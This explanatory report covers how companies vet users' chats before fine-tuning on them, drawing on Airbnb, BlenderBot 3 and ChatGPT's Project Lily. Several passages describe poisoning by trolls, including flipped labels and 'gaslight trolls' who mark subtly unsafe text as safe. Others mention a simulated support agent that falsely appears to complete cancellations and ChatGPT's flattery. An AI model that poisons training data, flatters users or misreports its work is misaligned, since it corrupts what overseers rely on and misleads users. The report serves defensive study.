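# Human review and automatic approval of user data before it is used to fine-tune AI models

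## How user interactions become training data, and where they are checked

Companies that run AI assistants can use what people type into them to improve the next version. They usually do this by fine-tuning, which means further training an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. An example might be a customer's question with a good answer, or two answers to the same question with a record of which one the customer preferred. Much of the data companies collect is unfit for training. The answer may be wrong, the user may have been abusive, or the text may contain a card number. Occasionally an example is poisoned, meaning that someone wrote it deliberately to change how the model behaves. Companies therefore use review gates, which are any checks that an example must pass before the company trains on it.

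At some gates, people work through an approval queue, a list of examples waiting to be accepted, corrected or rejected. At others, a program decides. It can give each example a quality score, an estimate of how good the example is for training, and admit everything above a chosen threshold. Auto-approval means that an example enters the training set by rule, without anyone looking at it.

### One support chat, from log to release

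Suppose a guest writes to a travel company to ask whether she will get her money back if she cancels tomorrow. Whether the company may train on her chat depends on the terms she accepted and any opt-out it offers. The company's supplier may also have rules. Microsoft, for example, states that it does not use customers' data to train models shared between customers, though it does offer fine-tuning to customers who want their own model. If the chat is usable, software logs it as a trace, a step-by-step record of what she wrote, what the system looked up and what the model answered. A program can then replace names, phone numbers and card numbers with placeholders. Card numbers are easy to find because they follow a pattern, but identifying descriptions such as "my sister, who runs the bakery by the station" are much harder to find.

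Airbnb's paper *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2025) gives an unusually full account of the remaining steps. It describes a pilot in which 40 support workers labelled a model's suggestions while serving real customers. For each case, the system looked up help articles and showed the worker two draft replies. The worker marked which draft was better and by how much, whether they would use it and why, which articles were relevant, and what information was missing. The pilot collected labels from more than 5,000 cases, about eleven per worker per day.

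Human reviewers, who checked a sample, and an LLM judge (a language model that scores or classifies examples) then scored the labels by comparing them with what the worker had sent. For example, a label is inconsistent if the worker preferred draft A but sent draft B. Rules removed labels with low review scores or only slight preferences, and the LLM judge removed examples in which the answer strayed from its instructions. The judge removed 14.3% of the examples meant for the models that find help articles and 34.5% of those meant for the model that writes replies. Airbnb trained new models on the remaining examples, tested them on separate evaluation sets, and deployed them at the support desk. An update took weeks, compared with three months under the old procedure.

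To measure the effect of the judge, which discarded a third of the examples, Zhao and colleagues also trained on the same batches without it. The search step found 70.8% of the relevant articles with the judge and 67.0% without it. The overlap between the sources the model cited and those a human cited was also higher with the judge, at 0.131 compared with 0.112. Helpfulness and correctness barely changed.

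### What the model learns from a user

The guest's chat can be used to train the model in several ways, each of which can go wrong differently. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the answers in the examples, including their mistakes. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide to a service the company is now winding down, recommends starting with 50 well-made examples, and in a set that small a few bad ones are a noticeable share. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* describes a model that offers to schedule a meeting when it can't, and advises developers to check their training data for the same false offer.

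A model can also learn from ratings. Preference tuning uses judgements that one answer is better than another, or that an answer is good or bad. Reinforcement learning trains the model to increase a number called the reward. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a version in which a grader scores every answer and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can be used to calculate the reward.

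Training data can also include what people do with an answer, as well as what they say about it. When Airbnb trained its model on the workers' stated preferences, helpfulness rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but the citation score fell from 0.123 to 0.109. Restricting the data to replies that workers had also adopted raised the citation score to 0.137, with helpfulness at 0.718. Presumably workers check a reply more carefully when they are about to send it to a customer.

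Even an unrated follow-up message carries information. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, show the model the user's next message and measure how much each token (a word or piece of a word) of its earlier answer gains or loses in probability:

$$A_i = \log \frac{p(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here x is the conversation so far, o is the user's next message and y_i is the i-th token of the answer. If a user asks for a bare yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains, the extra words have a negative A, and training makes them less likely. Fine-tuning on 14,000 real conversations that nobody had to label or rate raised one model, Qwen3-8B, from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0. This test measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's.

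### Three places for a gate

A company can check individual examples, the reward signal it pools from many users, or the finished checkpoint, a saved version of the model at one point in training.

A reviewer reading one example can catch problems that are visible in the text, such as an insult, a home address, or a refund rule she knows is wrong. She often can't see what happened afterwards, and sometimes the customer can't either. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) fine-tuned small models every night on conversations from a simulated customer-service desk. A separate model chose which conversations to include by judging how the customer reacted. It mostly judged the reactions correctly, but the customers could not see the database that held their bookings and orders, and they thanked the agent for work it had not done. One customer asked the agent to cancel all upcoming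 flights and said everything was perfect, although the agent had not done so. Of the conversations included because the customer thanked the agent, 80% were failures.

Checking examples one at a time also misses problems with the mix of examples in the whole set. Kongsilp ran the same experiment with a perfect gate, which admitted only conversations that the benchmark had confirmed as successes. Over 30 days, the larger model's overall exam score still fell from 23% to 13%. Nearly three quarters of its training examples came from airline tasks, where it succeeded most often. Its airline score rose from 28% to 35%, while its score on telecom, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. The sizes of these changes are uncertain because there were only three runs and the exams were small, but a reviewer rereading the examples would have found no errors in them.

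Analysts can check pooled ratings differently, by looking for patterns such as an overnight jump in approval of one topic, a few accounts supplying most of the votes, or ratings that rise while results on an expert test get worse. They can then give the ratings less weight or stop using them. But pooled ratings don't show individual conversations, so a wrong answer that users like counts as a success, and analysts can't identify it from the total.

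Testing the checkpoint shows the combined effect of all the training data. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 safety categories, each with a pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks a fine-tuned model that fails too many tests in any of them. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes automatic checks before and after training. Microsoft scans the training data for violent, sexual, hateful and self-harm content and stops the job if any of it is too severe. After training, it holds simulated conversations with the new model and blocks its deployment if harmful answers are too frequent. These tests cover only the behaviour somebody thought to test. A model that invents refund rules could pass all of them, and OpenAI tells customers to run their own evaluations. A failed test also shows only the category of harm, so the developer still has to work out which examples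 caused it.

### Counting a gate's mistakes

An example is good or bad, and the gate admits or rejects it, which makes four possible outcomes. The numbers below are invented.

| | Admitted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good examples | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Bad examples | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| All examples | 865 | 135 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of bad examples among those that reach the gate, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The miss rate is the share of bad examples that the gate lets through, here 10 in 50, or 20%. The share of bad examples in the resulting training set depends on both, and here it is 10 in 865, a little over 1%. If 500 of the 1,000 examples were bad and the gate admitted good and bad examples at the same rates as before, it would admit 100 bad examples and 450 good ones, and 18% of the training set would be bad.

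In Kongsilp's trial before any training, the model that read customers' reactions approved 50% of the successful retail conversations and 6% of the failed ones. The larger model under training completed only about one retail task in ten at the start. Out of 100 such conversations, a gate with those approval rates would admit 5 successes and between 5 and 6 failures, so more than half of the admitted conversations would be failures.

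Good examples that a check wrongly rejects get less attention, but they can matter just as much to the developers who need them. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025), a Microsoft customer reports that the data check stopped a training job over 70 violence-related items, which her organisation needed to build a classifier. Thresholds can also change without the developer knowing. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports that a model retrained on an old dataset with unchanged settings failed safety tests that the earlier model had passed. According to a reply, OpenAI had released an update to prevent this.

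### Why companies check, and why they automate

Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on Wednesday 23 March 2016, is the standard cautionary tale about learning from the public. Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* that by Friday Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, had apologised for its offensive tweets. Lee said that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". In eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a company spokesperson also blamed users who had set out to abuse the bot's "commenting skills".

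Microsoft did not confirm that Tay trained itself on hateful tweets within a day, though people often tell the story that way. An obvious source of the idea is Tay's website, which promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", as IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* noted. eWeek reported that Tay first parroted users and later generated hateful remarks itself. Both could happen without training, since a program can repeat a message it has just received and a bot can pick up a theme from the conversation in progress. So although Tay is good evidence that strangers will organise to corrupt a public chatbot, it is weak evidence about what a check on training data would have stopped.

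User data is checked before training partly to catch deliberate abuse, but more routinely to catch ordinary errors and private data. Human reviewers can deal with all of these to some degree, but there is too much for them to read. The median times for Airbnb's four labelling steps add up to about six minutes a case, and at that pace a million conversations would take close to 100,000 hours. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), a project to build models that imitate users, started with one million logged ChatGPT conversations and filtered them largely automatically. A moderation filter left 529,428, keeping only English left 284,168, and removing recurring templates left 135,901. None of these steps tests whether an answer is correct, so such filtering replaces only part of what a reviewer does.

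Speed and cost also favor automation. Zhao and colleagues found that the scores of their LLM verifier and their human reviewers correlated above 0.9, but they still relied on support workers to identify missing information, because that took knowledge of the job. Privacy is another argument for automation, since human approval requires a stranger to read every chat in the queue.

### How review software picks the chats that people read

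Several companies sell or give away software for this sorting. In LangSmith, LangChain's tool for monitoring AI applications, a rule consists of a filter, a sampling rate and an action. LangChain suggests sending every trace with negative feedback to a queue for human review, plus a random 10% of all traces as a spot check. A rule can also add matching chats directly to a dataset. *Use Cases*, an older LangChain guide, recommends doing this with every chat that received positive feedback, which amounts to automatic approval based on a user's thumbs-up. The guide describes these chats as good pairs of question and answer and lists fine-tuning among their uses. It also warns that user feedback may be biased and suggests that people inspect random samples.

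MLflow's *Review Queues* describes an experimental feature of a widely used open-source tool. A developer adds traces to a queue by hand or with a script and chooses the questions for reviewers, who can answer with pass or fail, a category, a number, or free text. In the version described in Databricks' *Collect structured human feedback with review queues*, a question can ask reviewers to judge the model's answer or to write the answer it should have given. Kafrouni writes in *Review Queues* that teams can also set rules to queue whatever an automated grader has flagged, then use the human verdicts to fine-tune the application and train a better grader. Microsoft's *Collect feedback and expectations by labeling existing traces* recommends that experts review borderline cases, cases that automated judges do not cover, and a representative sample of the rest.

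Default settings determine how much human review takes place. In MLflow, the first reviewer to finish a trace clears it for the whole team, so by default each example gets one opinion. Administrators can also deny a reviewer access to traces. LangSmith keeps a trace for longer once a rule has sent it to human review, unless an administrator turns that off, so the longer storage reduces privacy further, beyond the effect of someone reading the trace. In Datadog's *Automation Rules*, a rule may send at most 5% of matching records to a human queue, which pauses at 1,000 records. A rule that fills a dataset may take all matching records, up to 20,000.

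## BlenderBot 3: learning from the public when some users are hostile

In August 2022, six years after Tay, Meta released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot it intended to improve with the public's help. It ran on a language model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and could search the internet and store what people told it. Meta kept the conversations and trained on them later instead of while people were chatting, which left time to check them first.

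Only adults in the United States could use the site, and they had to agree not to provoke the bot into offensive statements on purpose. They could tick a box to keep a conversation out of the data Meta would share. They could also give any reply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and after a thumbs-down they could pick a reason, such as off-topic, nonsensical or rude, and add a comment.

The bot's offensive replies became news within days, as Fortune (2022) reported. Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's fundamental AI research, responded in a note added to the launch post, Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022). She called the replies "painful" to see but said public demos were necessary for building robust systems. By then Meta had collected 70,000 conversations, and users had flagged 0.11% of replies as inappropriate.

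Meta later published the data and a detailed account of how it had trained on them, which companies rarely do. The data consist of over 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes the training experiments, which used a subset of 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. Users had rated fewer than one in twenty of the bot's messages in that subset, with likes and dislikes about equally common.

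### Sorting the conversations and checking the ratings

Xu and colleagues used the chatbot's safety classifier, a program that flags offensive messages, to estimate how many users were hostile. They called a conversation adversarial if the classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and standard otherwise. They classed 60,128 conversations, about a quarter of the total, as adversarial.

The paper calls this cut-off "relatively arbitrary", and the result depends heavily on it. A conversation of average length (23 messages) needed two flagged messages to count as adversarial. With a cut-off of 1%, one flagged message was enough in any conversation shorter than 100 messages, and the adversarial share rose to 47%.

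Hostility also depended on publicity. Before the launch, Meta tested the system on people who came through a small advertisement, and they were much less hostile than later visitors. After the press coverage, many visitors wanted to talk about divisive politics, Facebook and its chief executive. A company that measures how common bad examples are in a trial with little publicity may therefore find far more of them after release.

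Xu and colleagues then hired crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Three of them judged whether each sampled message was good or bad. The majority rated 83.1% of the bot's messages good, but only 66.3% of the users'. In adversarial conversations, the users' figure fell to 45.5%, while the bot's fell only to 77.2%.

The crowdworkers also judged bot messages that users had already rated, which shows how far the two groups agreed.

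| What the user did | Messages reviewed | Crowdworkers judged good |
|---|---|---|
| Liked it | 2,965 | 89.7% |
| Did not rate it | 6,207 | 82.5% |
| Disliked it, other reason | 1,390 | 70.5% |
| Called it nonsensical | 1,515 | 53.2% |
| Called it inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% |
| Called it off topic | 1,495 | 38.4% |

A like is only weak evidence that a message is good. If a gate automatically approved every liked message, about 10% of what it admitted would be bad by the crowdworkers' standard, compared with 17.5% of unrated messages. A dislike is stronger evidence that a message is bad, but dislikes are too rare to rely on alone. Scaling the crowdworkers' verdicts up to the whole subset suggests that users disliked only about 6% of the bad messages, so a gate that rejected only disliked messages would miss about 94% of the bad ones.

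Rude users could still rate messages honestly. In adversarial conversations, crowdworkers approved 80.9% of the liked messages and 76.6% of the unrated ones, so likes were still informative, though less so than in standard conversations.

A disagreement also doesn't prove that the user was wrong, since a person may reasonably take offence at a reply that three strangers find harmless. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, sorted complaints from real chats and found that only 47.9% would apply to anyone asking the same question. The rest concerned the user's own wishes, such as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan.

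They also tested whether outside judges notice what users complain about. They planted errors in good answers and had a model revise each answer with and without a user's complaint. When only the revision that used the complaint fixed the error, an LLM judge preferred it just 54.6% of the time if the larger of two models had written the revisions, and 80.9% of the time if the smaller one had. The judge was a model and the complaints were simulated, so the figures don't transfer to Meta's crowdworkers, but they show how a reviewer can overlook a real fault that a user has pointed out.

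### From 23,000 reviewed messages to millions of labels

The crowdworkers labelled 22,928 messages, less than half a percent of the 5.2 million in the subset. To extend their judgements to the rest, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model, in this case a classifier that predicts whether people would call a message good or bad. The classifier was a language model with 400 million parameters, much smaller than the chatbot, so it could label millions of messages with little compute.

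The researchers also trained the same classifier on 94,428 likes and dislikes from users. It classified 80.7% of test messages correctly, compared with 88.8% for the version trained on crowdworkers' labels. In a separate comparison, training on only 1,931 reviewed messages gave an accuracy of 82.5%, slightly better than training on about 80,000 user ratings. Using ten times as many reviewed messages raised accuracy to 88.8%, and adding the users' ratings to those messages made almost no difference.

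The comparison favors the crowdworkers somewhat, because their own verdicts served as the correct answers. The main test also included only messages on which all three agreed, so it left out the borderline cases, where a classifier probably makes more mistakes.

Next, the reward model labelled all the bot's messages as good or bad, including those that no user had rated. For this step Xu and colleagues chose a version that had also learned from users' ratings and public safety datasets. It was 87.5% accurate, so it mislabelled one message in eight even among those that people found easy to judge. Such errors are a drawback of using a small amount of human review to label a large dataset. If the crowdworkers tend to approve a certain kind of bad answer, the reward model can learn to approve it too, and repeat the mistake across thousands of messages that nobody reads.

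Finally, they fine-tuned the chatbot on the labelled messages. It learned to reproduce the good ones in the usual way. For the bad ones they used Cringe loss, which compares each token of the message with another token to which the chatbot assigns a high probability at that point, and makes the bad token less probable.

The researchers tested several ways of training a smaller chatbot, with 3 billion parameters, on the conversations. They scored each version by the share of its replies that the reward model approved. The original chatbot scored 83.3%. Adding all the bot's messages without sorting them raised the score only to 84.2%, and adding all the users' messages lowered it to 79.0%. Training directly on users' likes and dislikes gave 85.1%. Training with the reward model's labels gave 90.4%, and labels from a reward model trained only on users' ratings still gave 89.5%.

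Judging by those scores, labeling every message mattered more than having crowdworkers supply the labels. But a chatbot trained on the reward model's labels will naturally produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Xu and colleagues also measured how many words the replies shared with answers from members of the lab. On that measure, the original scored 16.5, the version based only on users' ratings 16.8, and the version that included crowdworkers' labels 17.5. So the crowdworkers probably contributed more than the first scores suggest.

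### BlenderBot 3x and its safety tests

The full-size successor, BlenderBot 3x, went through three rounds of this training. Approval was automatic, but people looked at the errors between rounds. After the first round, they found that the reward model missed some poor replies, so they added simple rules to catch repeated phrases and missing punctuation. They also raised the threshold so that an example counted as good or bad only if the reward model's confidence was above 80%, and they discarded approved examples from any user who had sent unsafe messages.

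Crowdworkers then compared the models' replies in 213 conversations that had been harmless up to that point. They judged 85.3% of BlenderBot 3's replies good, compared with 88.7% of the new model's after one round, 90.9% after two and 94.4% after three. The share of inappropriate replies fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. Members of the public on Meta's site also liked more of the new model's messages than the old model's (3.47% compared with 2.12%) and disliked slightly fewer (1.40% compared with 1.63%).

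Training on the reward model's labels improved the 3-billion-parameter chatbot's replies but made them less safe in the most hostile conversations. Xu and colleagues tested safety separately, using conversations with different levels of hostility. In the most hostile ones, the original chatbot gave a safe reply 64.2% of the time, compared with 59.8% after the training. They suggest this happened because the reward model judged many qualities besides safety, and because some of the messages it approved may have been unsafe.

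To fix this, they added examples of the bot responding to unsafe conversations by suggesting another subject. When the response was always the same sentence, the bot was safe 99.4% of the time in the most hostile conversations, but it began using the sentence almost everywhere, and its quality score dropped from 90.4% to 39.7%. They then varied the sentence to mention the topic at hand, and added examples that discouraged the bot from using it in harmless conversations. This version was safe 99.6% of the time and kept its quality score of 90.4%. Classifiers measured both safety and quality, so we don't know how safe people would have found the replies.

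The reviewed conversations also improved the safety classifier. After retraining, its score on unsafe messages from the public site rose from 51 to 98 out of 100. The old score was low partly because the classifier had been running on the site, so the bot's unsafe messages in the data were ones it had already missed. The retrained classifier did about as well as the old one on three of four older public datasets, but on the fourth, a collection of deliberately difficult messages, the score fell from 86 to 79.

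### Judging the message or judging the user

Training for BlenderBot 3x excluded examples partly based on who wrote them. The idea came from a companion study, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which calls honest users helpers and dishonest ones trolls. A single wrong label could be a mistake, but a user who gives many is probably careless or malicious.

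The researchers took messages that crowdworkers had already labelled safe or unsafe and divided them among simulated users, about ten messages each. Half the users were helpers, who kept the correct labels, and half were trolls, who reversed 80% of their labels in the main test. The researchers then used each method to train a classifier on 200 of these messages, a deliberately small number, and tested how well it recognised unsafe messages in a clean test set.

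All the filters started in the same way. They trained a model on part of the data, had it predict the labels of the remaining messages, and compared its predictions with the users' labels. What they did with the disagreements differed:

- Per-example removal deleted every message whose label the model disagreed with.
- Per-user removal deleted all of a user's messages if the model disagreed with too many of them.
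- The combined method removed the worst users completely, then removed individual suspicious messages from everyone else.
- Soft removal gave each message a score based on both the message and its author's record.

The score for soft removal is

$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\,g(x)$$

f(x) is the probability that the model gives to the label the user chose, g(x) is the average of f over the same user's other messages, and α sets how much the message counts relative to the user's record. If a doubtful label has f = 0.4 and α is 0.5, the score is 0.65 when the user's other labels average 0.9, and 0.30 when they average 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the label would pass only if it came from the first user.

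The table shows how often the resulting classifiers were wrong.

| Method | All users honest | Trolls reverse labels | Trolls mark everything safe | Trolls send only disguised unsafe text, marked safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4% | 31% | 21% | 21% |
| Per-example removal | 5% | 19% | 20% | 31% |
| Per-user removal | 6% | 23% | 20% | 38% |
| Combined | 5% | 12% | 10% | 28% |
| Soft removal | 4% | 15% | 17% | 30% |
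| Perfect removal of troll data | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Ju and colleagues conclude that taking the user into account works best, but it did so only when combined with checking each message. When trolls reversed labels, banning whole users worked worse than checking messages one by one, because a fifth of the trolls' labels were correct and the ban threw those away too. The combined method caught 83% of the troll data in that test, but only 54% of what it removed was troll data. Discarding that much other data is a significant loss when there are just 200 examples to begin with.

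They also tried soft removal on 527 messages that real people had sent to BlenderBot 3. Three crowdworkers judged each message. Soft removal identified bad messages more accurately than a filter that ignored the user's other messages, but the test did not involve users' ratings of the bot.

When Xu and colleagues removed suspicious users' ratings from the actual data, the reward model's accuracy rose from 80.7% to 82.0%, still well below the 88.8% they reached with crowdworkers' labels. One likely reason for the small gain is that most real raters were sincere, so the filter had less to remove than in a simulation where half the users were trolls.

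### When trust in users fails

Every filter shown in the table made the classifier worse than no filter when trolls submitted only subtly unsafe text and marked it safe. The study calls these users gaslight trolls. Per-example removal found only 12% of their data. A model that can't detect what is wrong with a message will also label it safe. The researchers suspect the filters failed partly because nobody in the data had labelled such messages correctly. The lack of correct labels can't explain everything, because per-user removal identified 63% of this troll data without removing any honest data and still produced the worst classifier, with an error rate of 38%.

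Trust scores also depend on a user's history. The simulated users had about ten messages each, but a visitor who rates one reply and leaves provides no other ratings to compare it with. Someone could also behave well to earn trust and misuse it later. Ju and colleagues did not test that, nor did they study what happens when a model learns from filtered data over many rounds.

Later methods use trust scores to weight labels instead of deleting them. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate how reliable each annotator is while they train a language model on the annotators' preferences. The weight of a label is the estimated probability that it is correct:

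$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

Here p is the probability the model gives to the stated preference, and η is the annotator's estimated reliability. If p is 0.3 and the annotator is right 90% of the time, the weight is about 0.79. If the annotator is right only half the time, the weight is 0.3. The method then recalculates the annotator's reliability as the average weight of their labels. It raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by up to 7 percentage points.

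*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) goes further by letting the trust score become negative. If a rater consistently prefers the worse option, the method reverses the rater's preferences and learns from them. But the ratings alone can't show which raters are honest, because reversing every preference and swapping the trusted raters with the distrusted ones explains the data equally well. The method therefore assumes that the larger group is honest. In simulations with ten raters, it learned the right preferences about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered hostile ones. With one reliable rater and three hostile ones, it learned the opposite preferences in all 200 runs.

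These were artificial tasks with a handful of raters, but the same difficulty applies to a public chatbot. One person can open many accounts, so a company can't assume that most accounts rating a given topic are honest. It needs some labels from people it has reason to trust, such as those the crowdworkers provided for BlenderBot 3x.

### What the crowdworkers may have got wrong

Xu and colleagues screened the crowdworkers with a practice task but report no error rate for them. Having three people judge each message protects against individual slips. If each were wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be wrong less than 3% of the time. A majority vote doesn't correct mistakes they share, and a false but fluent answer could persuade all three. The published breakdown of bad messages has no separate category for factual errors, so it is hard to know how many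 the crowdworkers caught.

The final test would also have missed such mistakes, because crowdworkers judged the finished chatbot using the same procedure that had produced the reward model's training labels. Some of the rise from 85.3% to 94.4% may therefore have come from the chatbot getting better at pleasing this kind of judge.

The ratings from the public site are a more independent check, and they support the overall improvement but not every part of it. Crowdworkers rated 2.5% of the new model's replies nonsensical, down from 4.6% for the old one, but users called 0.52% of the new model's messages nonsensical, up from 0.38%. Users also complained more often about repetition. They rated so few messages that these differences probably represent only a few dozen clicks, too few to show which group was right. To find out, researchers would need messages whose faults they already knew, as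 in the experiments on human inspectors discussed later.

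## ChatGPT in 2026: contractors who read and rate real conversations

OpenAI pays contractors to read some of what people write to ChatGPT. Many people use it as a therapist, an assistant at work or a friend, whereas BlenderBot 3 was a public research demo. Cox (2026) described the contractors' work in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, published by the news site 404 Media on 14 September, using leaked documents and real prompts. OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors under the name Project Lily. They read users' prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies.

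Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Project Lily* that human rating is a standard part of training language models, and says what is new is the programme's size and its use of real chats. The use of real chats is less new than it sounds, since Meta's crowdworkers had already judged real chats with BlenderBot 3.

### What the contractors see and rate

The contractors don't see usernames. OpenAI tries to remove personal information before a chat reaches them, but it acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can still get through. The contractors can also see a summary of the user's memories, which are facts ChatGPT has kept from earlier chats. The summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026).

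OpenAI wants ChatGPT to stop presenting itself as human and to flatter users less. Its flattery had caused OpenAI serious trouble in 2025. *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (Tech Times UK, 2026) gives more details of the 404 Media report. Reviewers check whether the reply answers the prompt and look for flattery, condescension, emojis and stock AI phrasing. ChatGPT may write "I found some information", but not "I know what that's like".

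One reviewer called the work "very rote" and said the rules kept changing and often clashed. If that is typical, two similar replies could get different ratings in different weeks, and a model trained on those ratings would learn from the inconsistencies too.

Reviewers flag only obvious factual mistakes, so a polite, well-phrased reply that gives a wrong drug dose could get a good rating. Tech Times UK infers that other teams check accuracy, and reports that separate teams look for threats of harm or self-harm.

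### Why a rating is not an approval

OpenAI's help pages do not specify whether OpenAI uses the contractors' ratings to train ChatGPT, evaluate it, or both. It could train ChatGPT by using the ratings for preference tuning or to build a reward model, as Meta did for BlenderBot 3x. It could also use them to compare two versions of ChatGPT, which would not require adding any of the rated chats to a training set.

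OpenAI says one reason staff and outside providers may read chats is "to improve model performance", which could mean training or evaluation. Cox writes that the documents show contractors "training ChatGPT", while Tech Times UK calls the work evaluation. OpenAI mentions both uses in a separate notice about data that business customers choose to share. Both are plausible for Project Lily too, but that notice doesn't cover ordinary ChatGPT chats.

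OpenAI states in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that it improves ChatGPT by further training it on users' conversations, unless the user opts out. It promises to reduce the personal information in this data, but does not promise that a person will approve each conversation.

A few hundred people also couldn't read every conversation. Cox puts ChatGPT's users at more than 900 million. Suppose each had one conversation a week, and 500 contractors worked 40 hours a week at six minutes a conversation, roughly the time Airbnb's support workers needed to label a case. The contractors would read 200,000 conversations a week, or one in 4,500. At that pace, they would still read a million in five weeks. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users have filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies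 review millions of conversations without consent.

Project Lily may therefore affect ChatGPT a good deal without screening every conversation before it is used for training. If the ratings train a reward model, the contractors' judgements influence replies in millions of chats they never saw. But a bad conversation outside their sample could still enter the training data unnoticed.

### What users agree to

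The table compares the terms for personal accounts. The main sources are OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* and *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025).

| | OpenAI: ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Anthropic: Claude Free, Pro and Max |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | Training is on | The user must choose |
| How to refuse | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | Turn off "Help improve Claude" |
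| What may still enter training | Conversations in which the user rates a reply; sessions in a special-access cybersecurity programme | Material the user sends as feedback; chats flagged for safety review |
| Privacy steps before training | Reduces personal information | Unlinks chats from the user's ID; filters or obscures sensitive data |
| How long the company keeps chats | Until the user deletes them, then normally up to 30 days | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days |

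Anthropic introduced its choice in August 2025. New users choose when they sign up, and existing users got a pop-up window with the switch already on. Neither company trains on business customers' chats by default.

Opting out later has limited effect. OpenAI stops using new conversations for training once a user opts out. Anthropic also stops using stored conversations for future training, but its *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that the data stays in models already trained and in training already under way. OpenAI may also keep a deleted chat that it had already de-identified and separated from the account.

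A user who has opted out of training can easily trigger the feedback exception by accident. If they click thumbs-down on one bad reply in a long conversation about an illness, for example, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. OpenAI does not train on temporary chats unless the user saves them, though it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

The terms on people reading chats are harder to find. OpenAI states on a help page that opting out stops people from reading chats to improve the model, though people may still read chats to investigate abuse, provide support or handle legal matters. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review. Constantin reports that this applies to users who have switched training on, and that Anthropic removes account identifiers first. Anthropic's explanation of how it trains on personal data covers the filtering but doesn't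 mention that people may read chats to improve the model.

According to Constantin, Google tells Gemini users in the product that humans review some saved chats. Google said in its 2025 privacy notice for Gemini that it kept reviewed chats for up to three years, separately from the user's account, even if the user deleted the originals.

### Judging an answer takes context, and context exposes the user

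A reviewer often needs to know something about the user. In the previous section's example, a user got a pasta recipe and then said it should have been vegan. A reviewer who read only the request would find nothing wrong with the recipe. A memory summary could show that the user is vegan, but it might also show her town, job and divorce.

Flattery is especially hard to judge without context. If ChatGPT tells a user that he is right to stop speaking to his brother, the reviewer has to read what the brother did to tell whether this is flattery or fair advice. Removing the names does little to protect the user's privacy, because the story itself is sensitive.

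OpenAI's main tool for removing personal data is Privacy Filter, a model it released in April 2026 and uses a fine-tuned version of internally. It finds and masks eight kinds of information, including names, addresses, phone numbers, dates, account numbers and passwords, but none of the eight covers a diagnosis, a religion or an affair. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *OpenAI's New Privacy Filter* (2026) notes that the filter is also meant to catch descriptions that identify someone only in context. It adds that OpenAI warns the filter can miss unusual identifiers and ambiguous references, and describes it as "not an anonymization tool".

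On a standard benchmark, the released version found 98% of the personal information, a miss rate of 2%. Suppose a chat contains ten such details and the filter misses each with a probability of 2%, independently of the others. The probability that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 0.18$$

so a reviewer would see an unmasked detail in nearly one such chat in five. Real chats could be better or worse than this. OpenAI also reports a test on specialised text in which the combined score for finding personal details and avoiding false alarms was only 54% before fine-tuning and 96% afterwards, so the result on one benchmark says little about other kinds of text.

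Masking can also make the reviewer's job harder. In OpenAI's example, the filter replaces a product's launch date with a placeholder. If the user had asked how many working days were left until the launch, a reviewer could no longer check the answer. On the benchmark, about 6% of what the filter flagged was not personal information. A developer can adjust how much the filter masks, but masking less leaves more personal information visible.

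OpenAI recommends human review of legal, medical and financial text in addition to the filter. The review may catch what the filter missed, but it requires another person to read the text.

Meta has faced the same difficulty. It told Fortune (2025) that it limits the personal information its contractors see, but that contractors on projects to personalise its AI may see some. It is hard to judge whether an answer suits a particular person without knowing anything about them.

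### What EU law requires

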